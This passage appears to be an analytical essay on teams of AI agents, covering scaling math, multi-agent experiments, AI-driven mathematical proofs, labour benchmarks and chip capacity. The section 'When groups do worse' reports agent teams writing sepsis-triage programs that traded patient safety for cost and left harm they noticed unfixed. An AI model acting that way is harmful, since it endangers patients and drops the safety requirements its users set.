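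If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, the best of N separate attempts scores about μ + σ√(2 ln N). More exactly, the best of 10 is 1.54σ above average, the best of 100 is 2.51σ, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24σ, so each tenfold increase in agents buys less. A team of 100 gets nothing from this because it makes only one attempt. Ten teams of ten still make ten attempts, and each one starts from a higher average:

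| Task | Average agent | Average team of ten | Best of ten teams against best of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a machine-checkable proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | +188 percent |
| Classifying points in a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17 percent |
| Attacking a web browser | 3.75 | 5.40 | +17 percent |
| Placing advertisements | 62.0 | 74.3 | +1 percent |
| Speeding up a language model | 0.72 | 1.33 | −8 percent |

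Ten teams beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried a single large team on four of the tasks, and the ten teams beat it on all four.

This experiment also shows that identical copies can do better together than by trying repeatedly on their own, at least when one agent's discovery is useful to the rest. On the network task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. Both used the same model for the same time, so the difference came from what the agents shared. Eight of the 12 tasks showed this pattern. The benefit is still much smaller than that of combining a chemist, a lawyer and an engineer.

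For the same money, teams running on a model with 27 billion parameters beat the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. Better organisation, which is a software improvement, partly made up for the weaker model, but it did so by running more copies. Having a manager assign the work generally made the teams perform worse. Working longer hardly helped. On the network task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average by 0.7 points, while giving the extra 6 hours to a second agent raised it by 5.4.

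Using many agents helps less on reasoning problems that one agent can consider as a whole. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent matched or beat teams given the same number of thinking tokens on questions that required several linked facts. Each message between agents can lose information that a single agent would have kept. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that repeatedly improving one answer used tokens more efficiently than producing many answers in parallel, although the parallel approach finished sooner. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that groups did better on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but only by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points over a vote among one model's answers.

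### When groups do worse

Srinivasan and colleagues asked their teams to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. The data provided made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents than for programs the model wrote alone. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap for the same model was only 3 points. A safe result from one agent therefore does not reliably predict what a team of its copies will do.

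Agents in the sepsis teams tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each agent had a module to finish, and none was responsible for the patients. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but less of it on the news task. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Since the teams' programs were also cheaper to use, the result reflects the teams' priorities more than their skill.

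Widely deployed agents would often work for different people, which makes cooperation harder. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for everyone with a separate agent for each person. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen.

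Simple instructions fixed much of this. At a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents found urgent patients an appointment, and rebooked the patients they displaced, 70.5 percent of the time. Clearer booking rules raised this to 95.3 percent, so the agents were already able to do the work. One agent acting for everyone without those rules succeeded 84.3 percent of the time. But each setting needed its own fix, and a worldwide network of agents with different owners has nobody to write rules for all of them.

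### Against the best human experts

A low-level superintelligence, as defined at the start, must modestly outperform the best human experts and organisations on most cognitive tasks. AI has outperformed them most clearly in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with a smooth flow developing a singularity in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and carried a million-dollar prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model.

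Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures for the project. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each sent one message about every 20 minutes and produced about 48,000 tokens per message, so they spent most of their effort working separately.

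Looking only at the number of agents understates how much people contributed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its project on 1 September after hearing rumours of a solution. Knowing that a problem can probably be solved is useful. Buckmaster has also questioned whether OpenAI's model learned from the drafts he put into Codex. Even so, mathematicians working without AI had failed to solve the problem for decades.

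Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Williams (2026) reported in November in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. This 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function was the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Nobody has a version that people can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Problems like this suit AI unusually well because a computer can confirm the answer even when no person understands it.

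Ordinary paid work is a harder test. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on more than half of the projects. The index also compares agents only with a freelancer, while the definition of superintelligence requires beating the best experts and organisations.

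In a test published the same month, Epoch AI's staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks from their own work. No model met the standard they expect of an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

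The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. If copies of one model both write and check a report, the checkers may share this bias and approve mediocre work, in which case adding more of them won't help. In mathematics, a proof checker prevents this. A research organisation has no equivalent program for deciding which findings matter, so success at proving theorems may not carry over to its work. By these measures, AI was well past the best human experts in parts of mathematics by December 2026, but not yet on most cognitive tasks.

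### How many copies the chips can run

The deployment claim assumes that a great many copies can run at once. How many depends on the stock of chips. OpenAI's figures for the Navier–Stokes project imply that each agent produced about 41 tokens a second:

130 billion tokens / (10,000 agents × 88 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 41.

Suppose the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes about two operations, so a token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP, and an agent running at 40 tokens a second needs about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP a second. If a chip manages 10^14 useful operations a second while generating text, it can run about six agents, and a million chips can run about six million.

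OpenAI's costs suggest this is too optimistic. Its executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the cost was $3 million and a chip costs $2 an hour, the project used 1.5 million chip-hours, or about 17,000 chips for 88 hours. Each agent then needed 1.7 chips, and a million chips could run only about 600,000 agents. The difference could come from a larger model, the work of reading long documents and messages, or a higher chip price.

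Since the copies can work day and night, 600,000 of them put in as many hours as 2.5 million people with 40-hour weeks, and six million put in as many as 25 million people. Either workforce would make an enormous company, but a small part of the world's workforce. If each hard problem needed 10,000 agents, a million chips could run enough agents to work on 60 to 600 problems at a time. Running 100 million copies would take between 16 million and 170 million chips.

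Better software, like more chips, raises these numbers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year, with chips improving 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold. At a fourfold rate, a $3 million project would cost about $3,000 after five years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for almost three quarters of the combined improvement. But Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced models might need much more compute. In that case, companies could run vast numbers of agents like today's but only a few copies of the most advanced ones.
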